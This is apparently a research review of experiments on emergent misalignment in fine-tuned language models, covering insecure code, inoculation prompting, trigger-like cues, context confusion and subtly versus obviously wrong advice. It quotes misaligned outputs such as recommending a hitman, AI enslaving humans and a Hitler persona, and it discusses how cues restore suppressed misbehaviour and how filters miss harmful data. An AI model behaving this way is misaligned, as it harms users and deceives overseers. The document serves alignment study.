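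If context limits what abuse teaches a model, it does so because abusive comments tend to come from places where abuse is common, such as a quarrel or a hostile forum. The setting explains the abuse, so a model that infers authors from text needn't conclude much about how people behave elsewhere. A trade journal doesn't make dishonest advice likely. When a columnist there recommends slipping protection plans onto elderly customers' bills, the model should therefore count the advice fully as evidence against the character of people who write calm, helpful prose.

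Even without experiments, the argument has a gap. A quarrel explains the swearing in the rant about protection plans but not the recommendation to cheat pensioners, because people on both sides of an angry thread swear and few recommend fraud. If the model discounts the obscenities completely, the rant still contains the same endorsement as the column. The argument holds only in settings that make the endorsement itself likely, such as a forum where people compete to post the vilest opinion.

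Context might also work as a cue, as it did for the models trained on harmful fish recipes, which misbehaved mainly when a prompt had to do with fish or the sea. Explaining away would leave a model with a weak tendency to misbehave everywhere, whereas a learned cue would leave it with a strong tendency that appears only when a prompt contains the cue. A polite user is safe in both cases, but if the model has learned hostile language as a cue, a user who swears at it could trigger the harmful behavior.

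### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known evidence that a stated purpose changes what a model learns comes from the experiment that introduced emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks that never mentioned security. Every answer consisted of code with a security hole and no comment about it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's function also lets every user of the machine alter the copy.

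The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On the open questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. It advised one user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and it recommended that AI systems enslave humans. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while weaker models gave almost none.

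Three control groups help to show which part of the training did the damage.

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary programming task | Code with an undisclosed hole | 20% of answers |
| Secure | The same task | Sound code | None |
| Educational | Code with a hole, for a legitimate purpose | The same code as in the insecure set | None in the main tests |
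| Jailbroken | Something openly harmful | What the user asked for | None comparable |

In *Emergent Misalignment*, the forum post that announced the result, Betley, Tan and colleagues report ten training runs for the insecure group and six for each control, so one lucky run can't explain the differences. The secure control rules out the programming format and fine-tuning itself as causes. The educational control is more informative because its answers are identical to the insecure ones and only the requests differ. For instance, the user might want examples for a computer security class. In these tests, then, the same harmful code had a broad effect or none, depending on the reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the assistant's perceived intent matters, not just the content.

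This is good evidence that context can limit what a model learns from harmful text, but it applies poorly to abusive text. The computer security class supplies an innocent motive, whereas a hostile forum supplies a malicious one. If perceived intent is what matters, the rant should if anything do more damage than the column, since its author says he despises his customers and wants their money, while the columnist can seem to be trying to keep the queue moving.

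The jailbroken control looks more directly relevant because its harm is overt. A jailbroken model no longer refuses harmful requests, and the researchers produced this one by fine-tuning on examples of compliance. It accepted many more harmful requests than the insecure model did, yet behaved better on a range of other tests. The insecure model still refused most such requests but misbehaved when nobody had asked it to. These results don't establish that overt harm has narrower effects than covert harm, because the jailbroken examples were overt in what the user wanted, not abusive in tone. The user's request also explains the harmful answer, as it does in the educational set, whereas nobody asks for the abuse in an angry online thread. The jailbreaking examples differ from the programming tasks in subject and form too, which makes this comparison much less controlled than the educational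 one.

### What the educational control missed

The educational models seemed harmless because the test questions were nothing like their training data. *Conditional misalignment* repeats the experiment with seven training runs of GPT-4.1. On the standard questions, the educational models again gave almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. On one question about gender roles, the model answered "Women belong in the kitchen" when the note was included and gave a thoughtful reply when it was not.

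So in GPT-4.1 the innocent purpose had partly worked as a cue, and some of the misalignment still appeared when that cue was present. GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the same wrapping, which is closer to what explaining away predicts. Nadaf's results with a smaller model fit neither account, because the educational version did at least as much damage as the insecure one. It is hard to say from three models which outcome is typical.

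*Conditional misalignment* also bears on the premise's claim that calm harmful text carries no context, which implies that its lesson should spread. Insecure code without comment is about as calm as text can be, and its lesson does spread when it makes up all of the training data. But when the researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave under 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to format its answers as Python code. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 43.3% and 31.2%.

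The model had apparently used the programming format to tell the bad examples from the good ones, even though no abusive language marked the bad ones. Pretraining data always contain a similar contrast, because they include some calm endorsements of fraud and far more calm text that doesn't endorse it.

### Asking for the bad trait during training

Two groups independently turned the educational control into a technique that both called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a short instruction to every training example, telling the model to show the trait they don't want it to acquire. They leave the instruction out when they use the model.

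In their simplest experiment, which didn't involve harmful text, they rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned to do both. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English, although it had seen no English answers in that training. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

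Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which sharply reduced emergent misalignment from three training sets, including the insecure code. The models still learned the narrow task. One set contained nothing harmful, only odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it still made models somewhat misaligned, and the instruction reduced this too. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malign intent in such data, and that the instruction accounts for that intent.

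Their further tests support this reading. An instruction that mentioned the subtle errors in the code worked, but a nearly identical one that only described a model that writes code did not. In a two-stage test on a small model, they first taught it that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked almost as well as the direct instruction about Spanish, but "You are Alice" was a weaker substitute for the instruction about capitals, for reasons they don't know. A setting can evidently account for a behaviour if the model has already learned to expect the behaviour there. For pretraining, this suggests that a hostile forum can't account for hostile text early on, before the model has learned what hostile forums are like.

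Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing abusive text in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They took replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their opinions, and kept those that were both persuasive and toxic. The average reply scored 5.82 out of 10 for persuasiveness and 0.362 out of 1 for harassment. They fine-tuned a pretrained seven-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of these exchanges, with or without an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post". They then measured harassment in its replies to new posts. Four of the five instructions that asked for abuse led to less harassment than a baseline in which the researchers only asked for good behaviour at test time. Strongly worded instructions worked better than mild ones. The instruction that failed asked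 for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, which describes an insult only indirectly.

Wichers and colleagues also asked the trained models to be mean, and the inoculated model was again less abusive than the ordinary one. If the instruction had simply become a cue for abuse, we would expect at least as much abuse when it returned. The result fits explaining away better, and it is probably the best support in these experiments for the idea that explaining why a text is abusive weakens what a model learns from the abuse. But an explicit order to be disrespectful explains the abuse much more clearly than a quarrelsome thread does. The training prompts already contained a forum post, and the instruction still made a difference, so the forum setting alone had not fully explained the abuse. The new posts also came from the same kind of exchange, so the experiment doesn't show whether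 a model that learned abuse from Reddit would be abusive, or dishonest, in a conversation about spreadsheets.

Across their other tasks, Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction inoculates better if it draws out more of the bad behaviour before training. The correlations were 0.57 for both cheating on programming tests and agreeing with a user's wrong sums, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.90 for a task in which the model could learn a false rule about restaurant reviews. This is roughly what we would expect from explaining away, because the model has less to learn from training if the instruction already makes the behaviour likely.

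However, some prompts can bring back behaviour that inoculation had suppressed, even when they don't ask for it. *Conditional misalignment* reports that models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers under the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same paper tests a set of training examples that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the identity of Adolf Hitler when a question has a particular format. The researchers inoculated against this with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation, seven of the ten models did so at most 1% of the time without a system prompt, and the inoculation failed in one run. When the inoculation instruction was restored, the rate in the successful runs was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt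 any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates. The models seem to have tied the behaviour partly to the instruction's wording or form rather than to its meaning.

A model that has learned to associate abuse with hostile threads might also produce it when a frightened user swears, or when a moderator pastes in an abusive comment and asks for help.

How surprising the training text is to the model also matters. When the researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 and trained it on obviously false trivia answers it had written itself, it later gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original instruction. When another model had written the trivia answers, the figure was 21.6%. Nearly all pretraining text comes from other writers, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to pretraining, if either is.

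### Sources that proved reliable

Context might also give the calm text more influence. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, observe that a Wikipedia article is more useful for predicting what other texts contain than a post on 4chan, an anonymous and often offensive forum. Training might therefore teach a model to absorb more from sources like Wikipedia. They call this implicit meta-learning because the model learns how to learn without any special procedure for it.

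Their experiment uses artificial sources, so the model has learned nothing about them beforehand. They built a set of facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so Cleopatra might become "xyz". They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

1. The model saw questions and answers about the aliases ("What did xyz do?" "Queen"), and separate statements of who each alias was. Each statement began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the unreliable tag never did.
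2. The model saw statements about new aliases, again with both tags but without any questions or answers. All of these statements were correct.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger in larger models. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in the first.

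A variation on the first stage had a more worrying result. The reliable tag marked true statements for 95% of people and false ones for the rest, while the unreliable tag did the reverse. The model learned the reliable source's occasional false statements more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false ones. If calm, well-edited prose works like the reliable tag, a model could learn a falsehood written in that voice because the voice is usually right. The column about protection plans depends on such a falsehood. Its advice looks considerate only to a reader who believes its claim that most older customers would rather not discuss the small print.

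However, the experiment concerns facts about who is who. Accepting that customers dislike small print is different from acquiring a disposition to exploit them, and the paper doesn't test dispositions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that, when they asked directly for an alias's name, the model did better with a third tag it had not seen before than with the reliable one. This result, which they can't explain, means that "trust" slightly overstates what the model had learned, though discounting bad sources would be enough for the argument about 4chan.

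Text can also be useful for prediction without being calm in tone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread material such as conspiracy theories could look reliable to a model because so many texts agree with one another. A forum whose members repeat the same slurs and false statistics is very consistent in this sense.

### Boundaries in unexpected places

The premise holds only if the model draws the line between contexts roughly where a person would. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on 1,000 answers that were proper in their setting. One set concerned animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then asked the models about people, for example in hiring.

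Before the training, between 0.6 and 3.4% of the answers about people were misaligned. Afterwards, between 29.2 and 51.1% were, depending on the model. Training on answers that encouraged researchers to keep and share data had a similar effect on questions about app users' private data, where the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Training on descriptions of real dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, also made advice on human safety worse, although two of the models had already given poor advice. Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion.

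Unlike emergent misalignment, the effect stays narrow. No model exceeded 2% misalignment on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. The effect depends on the form of the question. The models had very similar internal representations of the training and test questions, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. Reducing that similarity during training reduced the misalignment in most cases. Rewording the test questions also reduced it, but only partly.

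The same thing happened to a lesser extent with Dolly, an existing set of ordinary instructions and answers. Bakman and colleagues picked out 391 examples in which the model has to choose among options, such as picking which vehicles to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more willing to name a group of job applicants to avoid, such as older or disabled people, than models trained on 391 random examples from the same set.

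So an obvious setting, such as a stable, doesn't reliably stop a model from applying a lesson about horses to questions about women. This weakens the premise that context limits what abusive text teaches, since the model may also apply lessons from a hostile forum elsewhere. But it lends some support to the premise that calm text affects the assistant more directly, because the assistant's conversations have a similar form.

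It is uncertain how much of this carries over to pretraining, because contrasting examples remove the effect quite easily. For privacy, adding about 50 good answers from the affected domain to the 1,000 training examples returned the rate to its starting level. General safety examples didn't help reliably, even at four times the size of the training set. Web text includes plenty about fairness in hiring, but presumably less about whether to add a protection plan to someone's bill.

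Even an explicit warning can fail to limit what a model learns from a text. Bakman and colleagues cite work by Mayne and others (2026), in which models trained on documents that flagged a claim as false could become more likely to treat it as true. Flagging a false claim differs from adding moral commentary to harmful documents in pretraining, but if "this is false" doesn't always stop a model from learning a claim, an insult in the next line may not either.

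### Whether slurs work as a cue

Nobody seems to have measured whether slurs in pretraining data act as a cue that confines what a model learns from a harmful text to similar contexts. They plausibly could, since experiments with backdoors (arbitrary triggers planted in training data) show that a single unusual string can separate good behaviour from bad, and slurs are distinctive words that are far more common in some kinds of text than in others. But a model predicts text from left to right, so a slur can only help it predict what comes afterwards. If a rant opens with its recommendation and the slurs follow, the model learns to predict the recommendation without that cue.

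Calm text also contains cues to its context. Phrases like "at the till", "margin" and "protection plan" signal retail as clearly as a slur signals a quarrel, so a model may well apply the columnist's lesson only to retail. But shopkeepers ask assistants about retail every day, in the same courteous tone as the column, whereas few people write to an assistant the way people write in a hostile thread. On this view, calm endorsement does more damage because assistants often work in the context it came from. The extra damage would then vary by subject and would be smaller with users who are themselves abusive.

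The test with matched texts, in which one model learns from calm endorsements and another from abusive ones, could distinguish these possibilities if researchers asked about cheating customers in both polite and abusive language. If slurs work as a cue, the model trained on the abusive texts should give bad advice mainly to abusive users. If slurs explain the endorsement away, that model should give little bad advice to anyone. If it advises polite shopkeepers as badly as the other model does, the premise that context limits what a harmful text teaches is wrong.

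## Fine-tuning on subtly and on obviously harmful answers

The OpenAI researchers who found the toxic persona feature ran the closest thing to a test with matched texts. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on two sets of bad answers to the same ordinary questions, one obviously wrong and the other subtly wrong.

The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each combination of domain and kind of answer, and repeated each run with three random seeds, which makes 24 models for each kind of answer. Each model then answered 44 test prompts, including requests for help with a hangover, for ten ways to get money quickly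 and for the model's opinion of humans. A grading model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how evil they were, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

Models fine-tuned on correct advice stayed aligned. Both kinds of wrong advice made models broadly misaligned, to a similar degree in all eight domains, though the subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect on average. This is probably the best experimental support for the idea that a subtly harmful document shapes a model more than a blatantly harmful one, but it is weak, partly because of what the answers were like and partly because of how the grader counted.

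### What the wrong answers looked like

The paper prints examples from four of the domains.

| Question | Obviously wrong answer | Subtly wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nosebleeds after the sauna | Spend more time in the sauna so that the body adapts | Take a low-dose aspirin every day before going in |
| Police access to ancestry DNA in Virginia | Police can search every database freely | Police can't get the data without consent, even with a warrant |
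| Dashboard lights that flicker after a night outside | A minor annoyance, so drive on | Condensation on the gauges, so mention it at the next service |
| Lagrange multipliers, a method for optimising under a constraint | They need no constraints and beat every newer method | They always find the global optimum and work unchanged for inequalities |

The answers in both sets are courteous, with no insults, threats or obscenities, so both sets belong in the calm column of the table of stances and registers. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the effect of abusive language. "Subtle" here means that a user would have trouble noticing the error.

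The subtly wrong answers also don't approve of harm. The adviser who recommends aspirin, which makes bleeding worse, presents it as a remedy and never suggests that hurting the user would be fine. The columnist who recommends slipping protection plans onto bills tells the reader openly what the shop is doing, and someone else loses out. A model could learn quite different things from an adviser who deceives the reader and a columnist who invites the reader to join in.

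The two sets also differ in severity, at least in the printed examples. The obviously wrong legal answer would put a cautious person off a DNA test, which does little harm. The subtly wrong one would reassure the same person that neither police nor insurers could ever use the results. Similarly, the subtly wrong advice to take aspirin before the sauna is arguably worse than the obviously wrong advice to use the sauna more. Four examples can't show how common this is among 48,000 questions, but asking for subtle errors may well produce more dangerous ones, because people are more likely to follow plausible advice. If so, the subtle set's slight lead could be due to severity rather than subtlety. Length differs too, with the subtly wrong legal answer more than twice as long as the obviously wrong one.

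### Answers too absurd to count

According to a footnote in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than the others. The grader could set aside an answer as garbled, off topic, a refusal, or satirical or absurd, and the researchers then drew a new answer from the model. In one printed example of an absurd answer, the user has a neighbour who keeps walking on their lawn, and the model proposes tactics from a role-playing game, including cactuses, a bear trap and a hired game character on patrol. The grader's instructions were to count a harmful answer as harmful even if the model seemed to be joking, but a bear trap could injure a real neighbour, so the grader may have set aside some harmful answers as absurd.

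It isn't obvious which way this biases the comparison. Suppose that each kind of model gives 100 first answers, in the following invented proportions.

| | Obviously wrong training | Subtly wrong training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 36 | 41 |
| Absurd answers | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless answers | 54 | 57 |
| Misalignment rate if absurd answers are redrawn | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| Rate if absurd answers count as misaligned | 46% | 43% |
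| Rate if absurd answers count as harmless | 36% | 41% |

With redrawing, the subtle set produces slightly more misbehaviour than the obvious set, as in the real experiment. Counting the absurd answers as misbehaviour would put the obvious set ahead, while counting them as harmless would widen the subtle set's lead. Either choice is defensible, since an assistant that mocks someone who asked for help is no longer behaving decently, but few people will follow its advice. All the advice-trained models gave few invalid answers, so redrawing can't have hidden a large difference between the two sets. The reported difference was slight, though, and its direction may depend on how the absurd answers are treated.

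### Sarcasm and understatement

The researchers also gave the models a wider set of 179 prompts and scored different kinds of misbehaviour separately. On these prompts, the two sets of wrong answers led to systematically different results. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were less likely to recommend illegal actions or give absurd answers than models trained on obviously wrong advice.

The models' internal features differed in a similar way. Of the ten features that most strongly control misalignment in GPT-4o, training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate one for sarcasm and satire and another for sarcasm in fiction. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the feature for understatement. The sarcasm-in-fiction feature also most readily produces absurd answers when researchers add it to the original model, which suggests that the features partly explain the behaviour.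 The evidence is limited because the comparison of that feature with absurd answers used one training run per dataset, and no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

So the models seem to have picked up some of the manner of their training text as well as its harmfulness. The model trained on text that exaggerates jokes and suggests crimes, while the one trained on text that plays things down gives bad advice more quietly. This fits the premise that manner helps determine which character a model takes on. It gives less support to the claim that one manner shapes a model *more*, since the overall rates were nearly the same.

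The researchers chose which features to test by ranking them using nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. A feature that matters only after subtly wrong training could therefore have ranked too low for them to test. However, they say the most relevant features come up consistently whichever misaligned model they start from, which makes a serious omission less likely.

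They also added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o and, without any further training, checked how well it predicted the training answers. Prediction improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. The wrong advice was courteous throughout, yet GPT-4o predicted it better with the addition of a feature associated with comic villains. This goes against the idea that a model keeps polite and nasty characters well apart, as it would if it grouped authors mainly by manner.

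In the same paper, the researchers mixed subtly wrong health advice into correct health advice, and mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared once three quarters of the examples were insecure. They did not test the same mixtures with obviously wrong health advice. That comparison would have been useful because subtle advice might cause more misalignment than obvious advice only when the bad examples are in the minority.

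Fine-tuning GPT-4o on real human mistakes caused much less misalignment. The researchers used people's wrong answers to mathematics problems and vulnerable code from public repositories. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, under 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. The wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote on request evidently contain something that ordinary human errors lack.

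### Errors the model can recognise

One possible difference is whether the model can tell that an answer is wrong. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowingly Wrong*, using five levels of error in school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They built on work by Chen and colleagues, who had used two levels and found that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made a model more inclined to an "evil" character.

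They made the answers in three steps.

1. They asked a model for an incorrect answer to each question.
2. They asked it to rewrite the answer three times, making it more wrong each time.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and they sorted the versions into five groups. In mathematics, a solution with a single wrong step scored 3 or 4, and a nonsensical one 9 or 10.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on each group and asked it questions unrelated to the training data. In mathematics, training on the least wrong group led to 4% misaligned answers, and training on the most wrong group led to over 60%. The other subjects showed the same pattern. In all four subjects, how misaligned the model became had a correlation above 0.8 with how implausible the training answers were to the original model.

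Obvious errors did far more damage than subtle ones here, whereas in OpenAI's experiment subtle errors did slightly more. This is probably because "subtle" means different things in the two experiments. GPT-4o wrote OpenAI's subtly wrong answers after being told to be wrong, so it could probably recognise the errors even if a user couldn't. The model itself might not notice a wrong step in the middle of a sum. If a model infers what sort of author would write an answer, it should treat such a slip differently from an obvious error, because an honest tutor sometimes drops a minus sign, while someone who presents nonsense as fact is more likely to be lying or joking.

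If the same holds for moral errors, a calm text that approves of harm changes what a model infers about the author only if the model recognizes the harm. A large model would presumably recognize it in the column about protection plans. A small one might classify the column as sound retail advice and infer nothing about the columnist's character, although it could still learn the trick. The rant's open contempt is much harder to miss, which would give overt text an advantage whose size nobody seems to have measured.

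Villegas-Suarez and colleagues prefer an explanation that doesn't involve authors. After training, their models wrote the wrong answers to open questions but still gave the true answers a higher probability on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that this "internal inconsistency" causes the misalignment, because the model has learned to assert what it doesn't believe. The two explanations predict much the same results in these experiments, and they may describe the same thing, since a model with a dishonest character would also assert what it doesn't believe.

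### A false fact with a story around it

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to the way calm texts persuade. The researchers chose 12 recent facts from Wikipedia for which the model clearly preferred the true version, and trained it to assert a false version of one fact at a time. To generate some of the training answers, they instructed a model to answer as if the false version were true and never to admit that it was false. For others, they described a world in which it was true and what had followed from it. They deleted the instructions before training, so the training data contained only the questions and answers.

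For 11 of the 12 facts, training on answers from the coherent world led to less misalignment than training on answers from the bare instruction. A possible reason is that models trained on the coherent version mostly came to represent the false fact as true, as measured by a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's activations). With the instructed version, the misalignment rate was higher the more the model still represented the true fact as true (a correlation of 0.96 across the facts).

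A calm defence of something bad also describes a coherent world in which it seems reasonable. The column about protection plans does this by claiming that older customers would rather not discuss the small print. By analogy, a model that believed this might become less broadly misaligned than one that learned the advice without the excuse. It might also add plans to pensioners' bills without telling them but show no malice elsewhere, so questions about ruling the world would never reveal the problem. Explicit abuse rarely comes with such an excuse. The analogy is loose, because the experiment was about events rather than how to treat people, but it suggests that calm endorsement could cause harm through false beliefs while leaving the model's general character mostly unchanged.

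The false-fact data would also have passed an ordinary safety check. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, asked to score the answers for harm, flagged at most 1.2%. This fits the premise that filters let through inoffensive-looking text with bad effects, although the answers they missed here were false but not harmful in themselves. The same two filters flagged between 76 and 99% of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice, which is usually calm and helpful in tone. Filters built to recognise dangerous advice can therefore catch a good deal of harmful but polite text that a toxicity score would miss, at least in an assistant's answers.

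The researchers also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Chen and colleagues had proposed using these to flag suspicious data before training. The vectors distinguished the false-fact datasets from the true ones, with higher readings for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness on the false ones. But the readings were about the same for the coherent and instructed versions, so they couldn't be used to predict which would do more damage.

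### Which bad examples do the damage

Comparing whole datasets doesn't show whether the more or less blatant examples within one dataset matter more. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, examined this in three of OpenAI's domains: cars, careers and education. They mostly used OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

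They estimated how much each training example contributed to the model's harmful answers. The standard formula is

$$\text{influence of example } m = -\nabla_\theta\phi^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_m .$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $\ell_m$ is the model's prediction error on example $m$, and $\phi$ measures how harmful its answers are to the test questions. $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises a quantity fastest, and $H^{-1}$ corrects for the training error being more sensitive to some changes than to others. An example gets a high score if the change that would help the model predict it would also make the model's answers more harmful. Since $H$ is far too large to compute exactly, the researchers used approximations, then checked the scores by removing examples and retraining, with 12 runs for each condition.

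For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that labels requests and replies as harmful or safe. It labelled all the bad advice unsafe, but with varying confidence, which they used as a harm score. The results for career advice were as follows.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with most influence | About 40% |
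| The 20% with least influence | Almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | Little changed |
| The 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | About 47% |

The harm score does better in another test than in this table, where it looks nearly useless. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence score, split them into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. The most influential group led to about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth of the examples, and the least influential group led to about 20 points less. When they sorted by WildGuard's harm score instead, the more harmful groups also led to more misalignment, though the trend was mostly weaker.

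The two findings are consistent if the dataset contains far more bad advice than is needed to produce the effect. A random 5% of it, about 300 examples, matched the effect of the whole set. Removing the worst fifth still leaves thousands of bad examples, so it makes no difference unless the score used to choose what to remove is very good. Training on one tenth at a time removes this surplus and shows each group's effect alone. This test is more informative for the per-document reading, which is about the effect of a single text, and it indicates that more harmful text shapes a model more. The removal test is closer to a developer's situation, and it suggests that removing only the worst of a body of bad text may achieve very little.

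When half the training data was good advice, however, WildGuard separated it from the bad advice almost perfectly. Removing the examples it flagged worked about as well as removing the most influential ones, and a model trained only on the fifth of the data that WildGuard rated safest didn't become misaligned at all.

Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate bad examples for wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence, to find out what made some more influential than others. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong. Those printed in the paper include advice that a person returning to work explain the gap as undercover service for an intelligence agency, and that a paralegal hoping to move into tech learn outdated programming languages or get a certificate in typewriting. The least influential examples were merely unhelpful,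 such as recommending an introductory course to an engineer with 14 years' experience.

This is only moderate evidence against the idea that subtle text has more effect per document. The correlations were moderate, and choosing training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence did. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. Most of the printed answers also resemble those in OpenAI's obviously wrong set, and if the data contained few subtle answers, the ratings were unlikely to reveal the effect of subtlety. Part of the difference may also reflect how well the model learned the narrow task of giving bad career advice. It gave such advice somewhat under 80% of the time after training on the least influential fifth of the examples, compared with about 95% after training on the full set.

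They also found that an example's length barely predicted its influence, so the greater length of some subtly wrong answers probably doesn't explain that set's slight lead. The most influential examples differed between models. Influence rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes negative for careers and education. The effect of one document, written as a single number $e$ in the formula for the whole corpus, therefore depends on the model trained on it. A result from GPT-4o alone, such as the slight lead for subtly wrong advice, may not hold for other models.

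### What the standard questions miss

Most of these comparisons rely on one overall misalignment rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead measured eight behaviours separately, including abuse, hostility to humans, deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them against the facts). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts.

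They report each change as a share of the room that the model had to get worse. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A model that goes from deceiving in 60% of its answers to 80% has a shift of 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 points out of a possible 40.

They compared these shifts with each model's score on the eight open questions that Betley and colleagues introduced. The score predicted the overall amount of misbehaviour well but its kind poorly. It accounted for 79% of the variation in hostility to humans and 76% in abusive content, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, and in most of those pairs the largest gap was in deception. After fine-tuning on one set of wrong answers to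 mathematics problems, the eight models scored zero on the eight questions, but deception still shifted by an average of 0.31.

The standard questions are thus better at detecting models that have become openly nasty than ones that have become quietly dishonest. If calmly worded bad text mainly makes models dishonest, comparisons that use these questions are biased against the claim. OpenAI's 44 prompts come from the same source as the eight, though they are more varied and the answers were scored by a stricter grader. The near tie between subtly and obviously wrong advice could therefore hide a real difference in deception, or there may be no difference. Domingues and colleagues did not compare subtle with obvious training data, and they trained each model only once on each dataset. Before fine-tuning, most of the models were already deceptive on roughly half to two thirds of the relevant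 prompts, so a large shift in deception can correspond to a fairly small change in the raw rate.

Their results also varied widely by model. The average shift across all behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The near-zero value may come from the training method, which adjusted only part of that model's unusual design. Training on wrong mathematics left the score on the eight questions at zero in this study, but it produced over 60% misaligned answers in the experiment of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, which used a different model and different data. Given differences this large, a slight lead for subtly wrong advice in one model is weak evidence that subtle harm has the stronger effect.

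## Fine-tuning on coarse language without harmful content

The wrong advice in these experiments was polite throughout, so they tested harmful content without crude wording. Megasilverfist, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, informally tested the reverse in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025), asking whether a change of writing style alone affects how a model behaves.

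Making the training data took four steps.

1. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, wrote factual answers about topics picked at random from the titles of Wikipedia articles.
2. A second model rewrote each answer with frequent swearing, under instructions to keep the facts and advice unchanged.
3. Two models compared each rewritten answer with the original. They rejected it if the rewriting had added anything besides swearing, such as hostility towards the reader, speculation or contempt for a people or place. One of these two models had also done the rewriting.
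4. Megasilverfist read 30 of the answers that had passed both reviews and found them satisfactory.

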